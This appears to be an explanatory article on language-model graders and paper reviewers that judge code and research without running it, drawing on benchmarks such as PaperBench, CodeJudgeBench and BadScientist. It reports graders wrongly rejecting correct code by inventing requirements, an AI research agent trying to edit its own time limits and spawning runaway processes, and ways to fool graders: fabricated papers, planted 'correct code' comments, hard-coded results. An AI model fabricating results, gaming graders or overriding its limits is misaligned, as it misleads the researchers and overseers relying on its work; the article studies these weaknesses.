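# Language-model reviewers and graders that cannot run the code they judge

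## What is a model grader that cannot run code, and where is it used?

A model grader is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that scores a piece of work or decides whether to accept it. The work may be computer code, the output of an AI agent that does research on its own, or a scientific paper. Graders of papers are called model reviewers. Machine-learning results come from running programs, so the obvious way to check a result is to run the program again. Many model graders cannot run code and must judge the work by reading the text they are given, which sometimes comes with source code.

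### One claim, and the terms for judging it

Suppose a paper presents a program that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased, and claims 90% accuracy. The authors split 10,000 labelled photographs into three sets. The program learned from the training set of 8,000. The authors used the validation set of 1,000 to choose between versions of the program, and kept the test set of 1,000 until the end. The 90% means that the program labelled 900 of the test photographs correctly.

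The score is meaningful only if the test set stayed separate. If copies of test photographs ended up in the training set, the program may have memorized them, which makes the score too high. This mistake is called data leakage, and trying every version on the test set and reporting the best one is a less obvious form of it.

A reader also needs a baseline, the existing method that the new one is compared with. If the baseline reaches 85% and the new method reaches 90%, the new method looks five points better. But if the baseline was run with a bad setting and would otherwise have reached 91%, there is no improvement. A leak and a badly configured baseline are both silent errors, because the program still finishes and prints a number, and nothing in the paper may look odd.

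Programmers catch some mistakes with automated tests, small programs that run a piece of code on fixed inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. A test might give the accuracy function ten labels, nine of them right, and check that it returns 0.9. A pass shows that the function counts correctly, but the test doesn't check where the photographs came from.

Graders also need to be evaluated. Suppose a grader reviews 100 papers, 20 of them flawed, and flags 15 of the flawed ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of flawed papers it flags, is 75%. Its false-positive rate, the share of sound papers it wrongly flags, is 10%. Both rates matter, because a grader that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. Many studies instead report only the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 23,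 or 65%) and recall (another name for the true-positive rate). This grader's F1 score is about 0.70, and a perfect score is 1.

### Three levels of access

In manuscript-only review, the grader sees only the paper. It can check that the abstract and the results table both give 90%, that the figure is possible (90.05% would not be, with 1,000 photographs), and that the description of the split makes sense. These checks are useful, but they can't establish that a program ever labelled 900 photographs correctly, because a made-up 90% looks the same on the page as a measured one.

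In artifact-reading review, the grader also gets the artifacts behind the result (the code, configuration files, logs, data and raw outputs). It still runs nothing, but it can find the line that loads the test set, see 0.90 in the log, and notice that the baseline got a tenth of the training time. So it can confirm that somebody recorded a 90% and that the code looks capable of producing it, but it can only infer that this code produced this log. Duplicate photographs are even harder to detect, because a script that loads two folders reads the same whether or not they contain any of the same photographs.

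An executing grader can run the submitted code or checks of its own. It can repeat the evaluation, search the two folders for duplicates, and run the baseline with a fair setting. Repeating the evaluation can confirm the number, but leaky code gives the same 90% the second time, so the grader needs a further check to find out whether the number supports the paper's claim.

Real systems don't always fit these levels exactly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model reviewer for AAAI-26, a large AI conference, had a Python interpreter for trying out mathematics and snippets of code. But its input was the paper's PDF, so it could recompute an average from a table but couldn't rerun the experiment. For the 90% claim, it therefore counts as manuscript-only.

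### Where graders work without running the experiments

The largest official use in peer review so far was at AAAI-26, where all 22,977 papers that entered full review in the main track received one labelled AI review beside the human ones. The organisers kept scores and recommendations out of the AI reviews, which served as advice to the people deciding. Unofficial use is harder to count. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers reported using AI during peer review. It also cites text analyses that found signs of language-model use in 6.5% to 16.9% of review text at major venues.

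Builders of research agents have a more pressing need for model graders, since an agent can write papers faster than anyone can read them. The best-known agent is the AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and its university partners, which goes from an idea to a finished manuscript. Its makers grade the manuscripts with a component called the Automated Reviewer and also use the grades to compare versions of the system.

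Model graders also score code. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses a model's code review to decide whether a submission breaks the task's explicit rules. The model's rulings matched the majority of human annotators 85.2% of the time. *DevBench* (2026) has a model rate code completions for relevance and helpfulness, which are different from whether the code works.

In training, a grader's score can serve as the reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tests a reward model by comparing its preferences between pairs of papers from the same conference with those of peer reviewers. *AppliedScientist* (2026) uses a model reviewer in a related way, to guide an automated scientist's revisions with comments and then score the results.

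### Why graders go without execution

The most obvious reason not to have a reviewer run code is the money and time it would take. The AAAI-26 reviews cost less than $1 a paper, and the system finished them all within a day. One hour of computing for each paper would have taken more than two and a half years on a single machine, and many machine-learning experiments need far more than an hour.

Submissions often come without code to run. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found code with 40% of submissions to the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and with 74.4% of the final versions of accepted papers, so much of the code arrived after the decision. A newer but small sample is no better. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for making results easier to verify, reports code with 16 of the 74 submissions its authors handled as area chairs at recent computer-vision conferences.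 Even when a submission includes code, the data may be missing.

Confidentiality rules can also prevent a model from running the code. NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* forbids reviewers to share submitted code with anyone, "including any unsanctioned LLMs", so a reviewer who follows the rule cannot give the code to an unapproved chatbot.

Running code written by a stranger or a machine is also dangerous. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), the version of the AI Scientist paper with the long supplement, describes what happened when the system ran its own code with few safeguards. In one run, the code relaunched itself and processes multiplied out of control. In another, it saved a checkpoint at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments overran their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the limit. Isolated machines without unrestricted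 internet access contain most of these problems, but someone has to build and pay for them.

### PaperBench: a judge that reads the logs of a run

A grader that cannot run code can still get some of the benefit of execution if another part of the system runs the code first. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and asked them to replicate the experiments without access to the original code. An agent submits a folder of code with a script that should reproduce the results. The benchmark copies the folder to a fresh machine with a graphics processor, runs the script for up to 12 hours, and keeps the log and every file the run creates. A model grader, called the judge, looks at the submission only after this run.

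The judge grades each paper's replication against a rubric that the benchmark's designers wrote with one of that paper's authors. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 requirements in total. The judge marks each requirement pass or fail, and the final score is a weighted average. There are three kinds of requirement, and the judge gets different files for each kind. The table shows how each kind applies to the leaf example. Its counts are totals across the 20 rubrics, and the last column gives the judge's F1 against human grades.

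| Requirement | What it would ask about the 90% | What the judge reads | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code correctly compute accuracy on the test photographs? | Documentation, source code, the script | 3,674 | 0.72 |
| Execution | Did that evaluation run and record a figure? | The same, plus the log of the run | 4,076 | 0.82 |
| Result match | Does the recorded figure match the paper's? | Documentation, the script, the log, files the run wrote | 566 | 0.94 |

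A sufficiently good reader of code would need only the first kind, because correct code gives correct results. Starace and colleagues considered using only that kind but rejected the idea, arguing that it is "in practice infeasible to fully determine the correctness of code without running it".

The separate run also guards against an agent typing the paper's numbers into a results file. For result-match requirements, the judge sees only result files that are newer than the start of the run. The design still seems to leave a gap, because the judge does not see the source code for these requirements. A program that just writes 0.90 into a new file could therefore pass, though the requirements on code might catch it. The designers do not rule out loopholes, and they leave testing of deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

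Starace and colleagues tested their judge by comparing its verdicts with human grades on attempted replications of five papers. Running on OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge reached an F1 of 0.83 overall, against 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 model reached 0.84 at more than ten times the price. They call the judge a reasonable stand-in for a human one, though less accurate than an expert. The breakdown in the table shows that the judge did worst where it had only code to read and best where the run had already produced a number for it to compare. This difference does not isolate the value of execution, because five papers is a small sample and comparing two numbers is an easier task anyway. It does mean that 0.83 is too high a figure to quote for a grader that only reads code.

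PaperBench also has a cheaper variant, Code-Dev, which skips running the code and grades only the code-development requirements. This removes the need for a graphics processor and cuts the cost of grading from about $66 to about $10 a submission. With the same agent set-up, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since getting code to run and match a published result is harder than writing it. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (0.48, where 1 would be perfect), so Code-Dev scores are a poor guide to scores on the full benchmark.

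All these results date from April 2025, and both the agents and the judge are several model generations old. The judge may well do better on a current model, but no independent re-test seems to have appeared. The nearest outside evidence is *Paper2Code* (2025), from the same month, which used o3-mini to grade code that language models had written from papers. The o3-mini scores correlated with human judgments at 0.78 with reference code to compare against and 0.73 without it. Because a grader may favour code from its own model family, *Paper2Code* also had a Gemini model grade the code for 30 of the papers, and its scores correlated with o3-mini's at 0.73. The task and instructions differed from PaperBench's, so these figures are weak evidence about the 0.83.

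### The Automated Reviewer and what its agreement measures

PaperBench compared its judge with people who had graded the code. Model reviewers of papers are usually compared with conference decisions. The first version of the AI Scientist's reviewer, in *The AI Scientist* (2024), matched 70% of the decisions on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the current version, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. This version takes the text of the PDF, writes five reviews under NeurIPS guidelines, and merges them into a decision to accept or reject.

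Lu and colleagues claim that the Automated Reviewer performs on par with human reviewers. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The Automated Reviewer scored 69% on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which could not have been in o4-mini's training data. The human figure, also 66%, comes from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same submissions. Lu and colleagues note that the comparison is inexact because the human reviewers judged different papers from the Automated Reviewer.

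The NeurIPS committees and the Automated Reviewer had the same average error rate but erred in opposite directions. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee turned down 52% of the papers that the other accepted and let through 17% of those that the other rejected. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer turned down 17% of the accepted papers and let through 52% of the rejected ones. The second figure is reported as a false-positive rate because acceptance counts as the positive result, but for a grader meant to flag bad work it is the miss rate. A grader meant to stop weak work needs the opposite balance. The balance is easy to shift. In the supplement's tests, an instruction to reject when uncertain cut the share of rejected papers let through from 45% to 18%, raised the share of accepted papers turned down from 15% to 41%, and left the balanced accuracy almost unchanged.

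A larger difficulty is that the conference decisions used as a yardstick come from people who seldom look at code, let alone run it. *Position* counted 48 reviews of 16 submissions with code, and two of the reviews mentioned the code, only to thank the authors for the effort. NeurIPS tells reviewers that they are not required to read supplementary material. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) complains that conferences have mostly settled for having reviewers tick a box to confirm that code exists.

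The Automated Reviewer works this way by design. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* notes that experiment logs could enrich the reviews, but says they were left out to keep the comparison with human reviewers fair. That choice is sensible if the aim is to predict a conference's decision. The decision tells us something about a paper's novelty, clarity and interest, but much less about whether the 90% is real. If a committee accepted the leaf paper without noticing that its training and test photographs overlapped, a model reviewer that found the overlap and rejected the paper would be marked wrong.

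## How well can a model judge code by reading it?

Judging a program without running it is called execution-free judging. Whether a program does what its description asks is usually not a matter of opinion, so researchers can measure how accurate these judgments are. They can run programs on test inputs and record what happens, then ask a model grader for a verdict on each program from its text alone and count how often it is right.

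### Tracing a program by hand

To check a program without running it, a reader has to choose an input, follow the program line by line while keeping track of every variable, and compare the result with the one the task calls for. Choosing the input can be harder than following the program, since many faulty programs give the right answer for most inputs.

The Python function below is meant to count how many photographs a leaf classifier labelled correctly. It processes the labels in batches, and according to its description, the batch size always divides the number of photographs exactly.

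```python
def count_correct(predicted, actual, batch):
    correct = 0
    start = 0
    while start + batch < len(actual):
        for i in range(start, start + batch):
            if predicted[i] == actual[i]:
                correct += 1
        start += batch
    return correct
```

The error is in the `while` line. With four correctly labelled photographs and a batch size of 2, the function should return 4. At first `start` is 0, and 0 + 2 is less than 4, so the loop checks the first two photographs and raises both `correct` and `start` to 2. But 2 + 2 is not less than 4, so the loop ends and the function returns 2 without checking the last batch. Changing `<` to `<=` fixes it.

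Many inputs would not reveal this fault. If the classifier had got both photographs in the last batch wrong, the faulty function would correctly return 2. It would also correctly return 0 for an empty list. On the leaf paper's 1,000 test photographs, in batches of 100, the function would check only 900, and an accuracy of 90% would come out at about 81%, which would not look suspicious.

The reader must also remember the guarantee about the batch size. Without it, even the corrected function would skip any photographs left over at the end, so a reader who forgot it might reject correct code. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes a similar lapse. The models had to say whether a small edit changed a program's behaviour. In 32 of the wrong answers, which the researchers checked by hand, the model had judged a line without accounting for a constraint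 set earlier in the same method.

### Rice's theorem, and what the source leaves out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can judge every program correctly. This holds for any yes-or-no question about what a program computes, such as "does it return the right count for every input?", if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, we can write a function that first runs that program and then runs a correct counting function. The combined function counts correctly if the program stops, and returns nothing if it doesn't. A perfect judge of counting functions could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

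The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it leaves open whether someone can settle a particular case, so it isn't what limits a grader of short programs. A short argument is enough for the corrected `count_correct`: `start` grows by one batch each time, so the loop must visit every batch once and then end. The theorem also applies to graders that run code, since no finite number of test runs covers every possible input, so it can't explain why they would do better than graders that only read it. In practice, researchers work around the theorem. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that nobody can decide in general whether an edited program still behaves like the original, and it leaves edits that preserve behavior in its counts because they are usually rare.

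Missing information is a more serious problem. The wrong `<` is visible in the source, but other defects depend on things that the source doesn't contain:

- **The data.** If one file spells a label "healthy" and the other "Healthy", the comparison in `count_correct` treats every healthy leaf as a mistake.
- **The software version.** Dividing 900 by 1,000 gives 0.9 in Python 3 and 0 in Python 2, which drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers.
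- **The settings.** If someone types in the batch size when starting the program, the guarantee holds only if they typed a suitable number.

A careful reader can point out these risks but can't tell whether any of them occurred. Benchmarks for execution-free judging mostly use self-contained programs with fixed tests, so their scores cover only cases where the reader is given everything needed to judge the code.

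### Picking the correct program from a pair

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests. Jiang and colleagues took problems from programming contests and had strong language models write several solutions to each. They ran the solutions and paired one that passed every test with one that failed at least one. The judge sees the problem and both programs, and has to choose the correct one without running anything. In two other tasks, the judge chooses between two repairs to a broken program, or between two test cases, only one of which states the right output. There are 5,352 pairs in total, and guessing would get 50% right. Jiang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

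| Judge | Solutions (%) | Repairs (%) | Test cases (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 75.9 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.2 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 74.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 70.9 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
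| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 57.0 |

The main divide is between models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer and models that don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't, was not far above chance. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length, beat Prometheus-14B and a 70-billion-parameter model, both trained specifically as judges. This fits the idea that reading code well means tracing it, since a long chain of reasoning lets the model write down the variables' values.

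Even the best score, 82%, overstates how well a model would do at ordinary grading. The judge knows that exactly one of the two programs is correct, whereas a grader usually gets a single submission that may or may not be correct. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the models score each solution separately from 1 to 5, roughly half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs, the faulty one in 7%, and the same score to both in 47%. In another test, they drew five solutions per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct solution to every incorrect one. On solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge succeeded 44% of the time.

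Swapping the order of the two programs also changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour whichever program came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was least affected by the order.

These judges are all from mid-2025 or earlier, and current models would very likely do better on the same pairs. But the programs they have to judge have changed too. All twelve judges in one comparison were less accurate on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro than on programs by the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored 61% on Gemini's programs and 88% on Claude's. Stronger models seem to make subtler mistakes, so a 2026 judge may not be much more accurate on 2026 code than earlier judges were on the code of their time. People who build benchmarks still rely on the old figures. *DevBench* cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's 74.7% as one reason for choosing it as a judge, and its researchers found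 large disagreements between the judge's scores and human scores in 50 of 450 cases.

A newer study, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026), uses 517 programs that people wrote with AI help for 13 problems in a live contest. The organisers wrote the problems without AI and released them only when the contest began, so no judge could have seen them in training. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic estimated how likely each program was to pass. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random passing program above a random failing one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Gemini reached 0.77 and Claude 0.70, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Both scores are well above chance but too low for either model to replace the contest's own tests.

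When Amin and colleagues gave the judges the full problem statement instead of only an identifier, the judges' ROC-AUC rose by between 0.13 and 0.30. Combining all four judges did better than the average judge but worse than the best one.

### One small defect in a correct program

Programmers have long checked how good their tests are by making a small change to a working program, such as turning `<=` into `<`, and seeing whether any test fails. The changed program is called a mutant. Mutants are also hard for a model to judge, because the rest of the program is correct.

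In *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026) tested language-model judges on HumanEval-X, a set of short programming problems in several languages. The judges, especially the larger ones, did well on code that language models had generated, but they failed to tell correct solutions from minimally mutated copies.

The likely reason is that the two kinds of faulty code go wrong in different ways. Wrong programs written by a model often reflect a misunderstanding of the problem or an unsuitable method, which a judge can detect without tracing the code. A mutant keeps the right method, sensible names and usual structure, so a judge that relies on general plausibility has no sign of the error. High accuracy on ordinary wrong answers therefore doesn't show that a judge would catch the bad comparison in `count_correct`, and many silent errors in research code are that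 small.

Fedrushkov and colleagues also tried a method that asks for no verdict at all. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) given the text before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives a score for the whole program:

log p(program | task) = Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | task, earlier tokens)

This score did worse on generated code but consistently separated correct solutions from their mutants. An unusual symbol in a familiar solution lowers the score simply by being unusual, and solutions to well-known problems may well have been in the training data, so the separation does not show that the model detected the errors. The method might still help to find lines that deserve a closer look.

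Other judges have done better with small defects. *STMutants* (2026) used programs for industrial controllers, which repeat the same cycle and carry some values from one cycle to the next. Of 108 mutants, Gemini 2.5 detected 102, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 93 each. All three had perfect scores on two programs with clear boundary conditions. They struggled where a fault showed up only after several cycles, and program length did not fully explain the difference. The models still seem to be weak at keeping track of changing values. The scores cover only faulty programs, though, so they don't measure how often the same models would raise a false alarm.

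Amin and colleagues also checked for false alarms. They took programs that the contest had accepted, injected a single defect into some copies, and edited others without changing their behaviour. Claude scored 0.84 at detecting the defects and Gemini 0.75, although Gemini had done as well or slightly better on ordinary attempts. So a judge can be sensitive to small defects, but its accuracy on ordinary code is a poor guide to how well it detects them. Anyone choosing a judge to find small defects would have to test it on them directly.

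### Names, comments and developers' preferences

A computer ignores comments and doesn't care what a programmer calls a variable. A judge that really traced the program would reach the same verdict whatever they were. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested this with 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect human solution, from which they removed all comments. They then made six changes, none of which affects what the program does:

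- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment crediting an expert author
- a comment crediting a beginner
- comments that describe a different task
- variable names made of 24 random letters
- an extra function that the program never uses

The table shows the Python results for two of the judges. "Rejects" is the share of correct programs that the judge called incorrect, and "accepts" is the share of incorrect programs that it called correct.

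| Version of the program | GPT-4o rejects (%) | GPT-4o accepts (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejects (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.3 | 36.9 | 35.8 | 19.3 |
| "Correct code" | 7.8 | 49.0 | 17.2 | 34.7 |
| Expert author | 15.4 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 18.7 |
| Beginner author | 20.4 | 29.0 | 46.8 | 13.2 |
| Wrong task in comments | 39.5 | 17.5 | 51.3 | 14.5 |
| Random long names | 12.7 | 44.6 | 27.0 | 31.0 |
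| Unused function | 22.3 | 32.8 | 39.3 | 19.8 |

Most of these changes made a judge more lenient or more severe with correct and faulty programs alike. The comment "correct code" led GPT-4o to accept nearly half of the faulty programs, but it also halved the number of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same comment slightly lowered the sum of the two error rates. The comments about a different task did the most damage, moving accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points across judges and languages, compared with 4.3 for the random names and 3.1 for the unused function. A comment that contradicts the code is a real flaw, and a human reviewer would probably object to it too, but the judges were asked whether the program worked.

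The effect of random names is the strangest, since people find them harder to read. Moon and colleagues guess that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random one-letter names made the judge stricter, while longer ones made it more lenient. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the share of faulty Python programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to about 53%. Part of this increase may be due to the added length, since other studies have found that model judges tend to favor long answers.

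Telling the judge to write test cases before scoring made its verdicts less sensitive to the changes in the programs, especially for faulty programs, but lowered its accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

None of the six changes altered indentation or spacing, so the effect of layout is still unknown. The closest evidence is from Jiang and colleagues, who removed the comments from model-written solutions. They call the resulting decline significant, but average accuracy fell only from 70.3% to 69.3%, and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without comments. Ordinary comments seem to matter far less than comments that make a claim about the code's quality or purpose. Moon and colleagues tested judges from the GPT-4o generation, and the larger models were no more robust than the smaller ones. It is uncertain how far the results apply to current reasoning models.

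Graders often have to judge more than correctness, and their preferences may differ from those of the people they stand in for. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to predict which of two pieces of AI-written code a developer had chosen. The best judges were only 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, depending on the kind of work. There was limited room to do better, since on a small sample of 30 examples, the majority vote of human annotators matched the developer's choice only 67% to 83% of the time.

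Order effects also appeared here, in a newer model. On edits to existing code, GPT-5 agreed with the developer in 53.4% of the pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders, and in 40.8% of all pairs. In chat, judges liked longer explanations more than developers did. For code completions inside a file, they put more weight than developers did on whether the code worked and less on whether it was clear. The second difference is a flaw in a judge that stands in for developers, but it might be useful in one that grades correctness.

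### Correct code that judges reject

A judge can do harm by rejecting correct code as well as by accepting faulty code. When it rejects correct code, somebody has to look for a mistake that isn't there, and an automated system may "repair" a working program until it breaks. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured both errors. They collected a correct and a buggy solution for each of more than 700 short tasks from three benchmarks, then asked five models whether the code met the requirement.

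They also tested whether asking for more detail helps. The first prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked the model to explain what was wrong, citing particular lines, conditions or behaviours, and to supply a fix. The table shows the results on HumanEval, the original Python version of the problems in HumanEval-X. The first number in each cell is the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of buggy programs that it accepted.

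| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, and the longest prompt made them all stricter. On MBPP, a larger set of simple Python tasks, that prompt raised GPT-4o's wrongful rejections from 184 to 451 and cut its wrongful acceptances from 19 to almost none. But GPT-4o was then rejecting 88% of the correct programs, so the drop in wrongful acceptances is hardly evidence that it judges code well by reading it.

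This seems to contradict the finding that judges get better when they reason at length. The difference may be the order of the steps. In these prompts the model gives its verdict first and explains it afterwards, so the explanation can't inform the verdict, whereas a reasoning model works through the code before giving a verdict. GPT-4o's self-contradictions fit this explanation. In 93% of the 61 cases, it rejected the code and then wrote an explanation that supported accepting it. (GPT-4o also identified the contradictions, so the count is itself a model's judgment.) Jin and Chen's results are therefore good evidence against asking for a verdict followed by a list of faults, but much weaker evidence against letting a model think first.

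When models rejected correct code, they mostly claimed that it didn't work, and rarely complained about style or speed. In 48% of 4,190 such explanations, they claimed that the algorithm was faulty, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14% they invented a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13% they wrongly alleged a boundary error, and in 12% they misread the description. Boundary errors like the one in `count_correct` are common in real code, so a judge that has learned this can suspect any `<` it sees, and it can confirm or dismiss the suspicion only by tracing the code.

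Explanations were unreliable even when the verdict was right. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, the type of bug given in its explanation was right 65% of the time. The symptom was nearly always right, but it was often just "produces incorrect output", which is true of most buggy programs.

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, because the task descriptions are short and a reference solution can follow one of several sensible readings. Jin and Chen acknowledge this, and it may partly explain why rejection rates were higher on MBPP. The tasks also differ from other benchmarks in what counts as a bug. GPT-4o accepted only 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs, but in tests by Moon and colleagues it accepted 37% of the incorrect Python solutions that people had submitted to contests. The prompts also differed, but the gap is so wide that neither figure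 can be used as GPT-4o's general error rate in judging code.

The balance between the two errors matters even more in practice, because half the benchmark's programs are buggy, unlike in most real collections of code. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges them with its verdict-only error rates from HumanEval. It would flag about 98 of the faulty submissions and about 236 of the 900 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags would be false alarms.

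## Why do fluent papers and clean plots raise the score?

A grader that judges code by reading it has the program, while a manuscript-only reviewer has only a description of the program and its output. The reviewer can check whether the parts of that description agree with each other, but not whether an experiment produced the reported numbers. A paper consists almost entirely of claims like the code comment "correct code", which made judges more lenient even though they could check the lines below it.

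Suppose the leaf paper's test set has 500 photographs of healthy leaves and 500 of diseased ones, and a table reports that the program labeled 460 and 440 of them correctly. A reviewer can check that a bar chart shows 92% and 88%, and it can object if the text claims that the program does better on diseased leaves. But the chart would look the same if the authors had made up both counts.

How much we learn when a paper passes such a check depends on how often real and invented results pass it. Bayes' rule gives the relation in terms of odds:

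odds of invention after a pass = odds before × P(pass | invented) / P(pass | real)

If 10 of 100 papers have invented results, and 90% of the invented papers and 95% of the real ones contain no contradictions, then on average 9 invented papers and 85.5 real ones pass a check for contradictions. The check lowers the share of invented papers only from 10% to 9.5%. A language model that writes the numbers, text and captions together can make contradictions in invented papers rarer. Authors with real results sometimes copy a number wrongly, so invented papers could pass more often than real ones. A paper without contradictions would then be slightly more likely to be invented than a paper with them.

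A large claimed improvement can also raise the score, regardless of the prose. Reviewers usually assume that a paper's results are real, and on that assumption they should give a higher score to an improvement from 85% to 90% than to one from 85% to 86%, because the larger gain is more interesting. An inflated number therefore raises the score even if the reviewer reads carefully and doesn't care about style. This makes it hard to tell from a high score alone whether the writing or the claimed result impressed the reviewer.

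### The figure check in the AI Scientist-v2

Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist-v2, checks figures at two points using a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025).

The first check happens during the experiments, after the agent saves its results to files, writes code to plot them, and passes the plots to the vision model. If the vision model flags a problem such as an unclear label, a missing legend or a misleading display, the system marks that version of the experiment as buggy and may try to repair it. The second check happens while the agent revises the manuscript. The vision model gets a screenshot of each figure, with its caption and the passages that refer to it, and looks for captions that don't match their figures, poor legibility, and figures that appear in both the main text and the appendix.

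The checks that Yamada and colleagues list don't include comparing the plotted points with the saved results. This matters less inside the system, where the plotting code is supposed to read the saved files. But a reviewer who receives only the finished PDF doesn't have that assurance. A plot of invented numbers would pass these checks if it had a legend, clear labels and a matching caption.

The agent is also designed to favor experiments with clean plots when choosing which to continue. A language model selects the next version to refine based on factors that include performance, the course of training and plot quality.

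If a bar chart's axis starts at 85%, a bar for 90% looks five times as tall as a bar for 86%. A model that read charts well enough could catch this distortion because it is visible in the chart. But better chart reading wouldn't help a model catch invented data, which can be plotted with an undistorted axis and accurate labels.

The figure check also missed errors that were visible in the paper. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the agent's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, and one got scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. When they reviewed that paper themselves, they found a caption that misinterpreted a validation loss curve and a plot in which one model clearly outperformed another, contrary to the text. They also examined the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, which no plot in the paper could have revealed. Their summary of the workshop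 reviews includes requests for a better justification of the method and for tests on more architectures and tasks, but none of these three problems. This is a single paper that people picked from several runs, so it gives no error rate.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

The most direct way to test a reviewer that sees only the manuscript is to give it papers whose results are entirely made up. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) did this with a paper-writing agent that ran on GPT-5. The agent invented data, plotted it and wrote machine-learning papers around it without running any experiments. It got no feedback from the reviewers, and the study excluded hidden instructions to them, so a paper could succeed only through its claims and presentation.

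The reviewers were three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1), which saw only the paper. Their average score decided whether a paper was accepted. To choose a threshold, Jiang, Feng and colleagues ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. A threshold of 7 came closest to ICLR's own acceptance rate of 31.7%. Under a looser threshold, real papers that scored at least 6.667 had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers. Each model gives a whole-number score, so the two thresholds differ by one point from one reviewer.

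The agent wrote papers under six conditions, each with a different emphasis. The last column shows the share of papers for which at least one reviewer raised an integrity concern.

| Emphasis of the papers | Acceptance at 7 (%) | Acceptance at 6.667 (%) | Integrity concern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large improvements | 67.0 | 82.0 | 39.5 |
| Favourable comparisons | 32.0 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
| Statistical detail | 53.5 | 69.7 | 31.8 |
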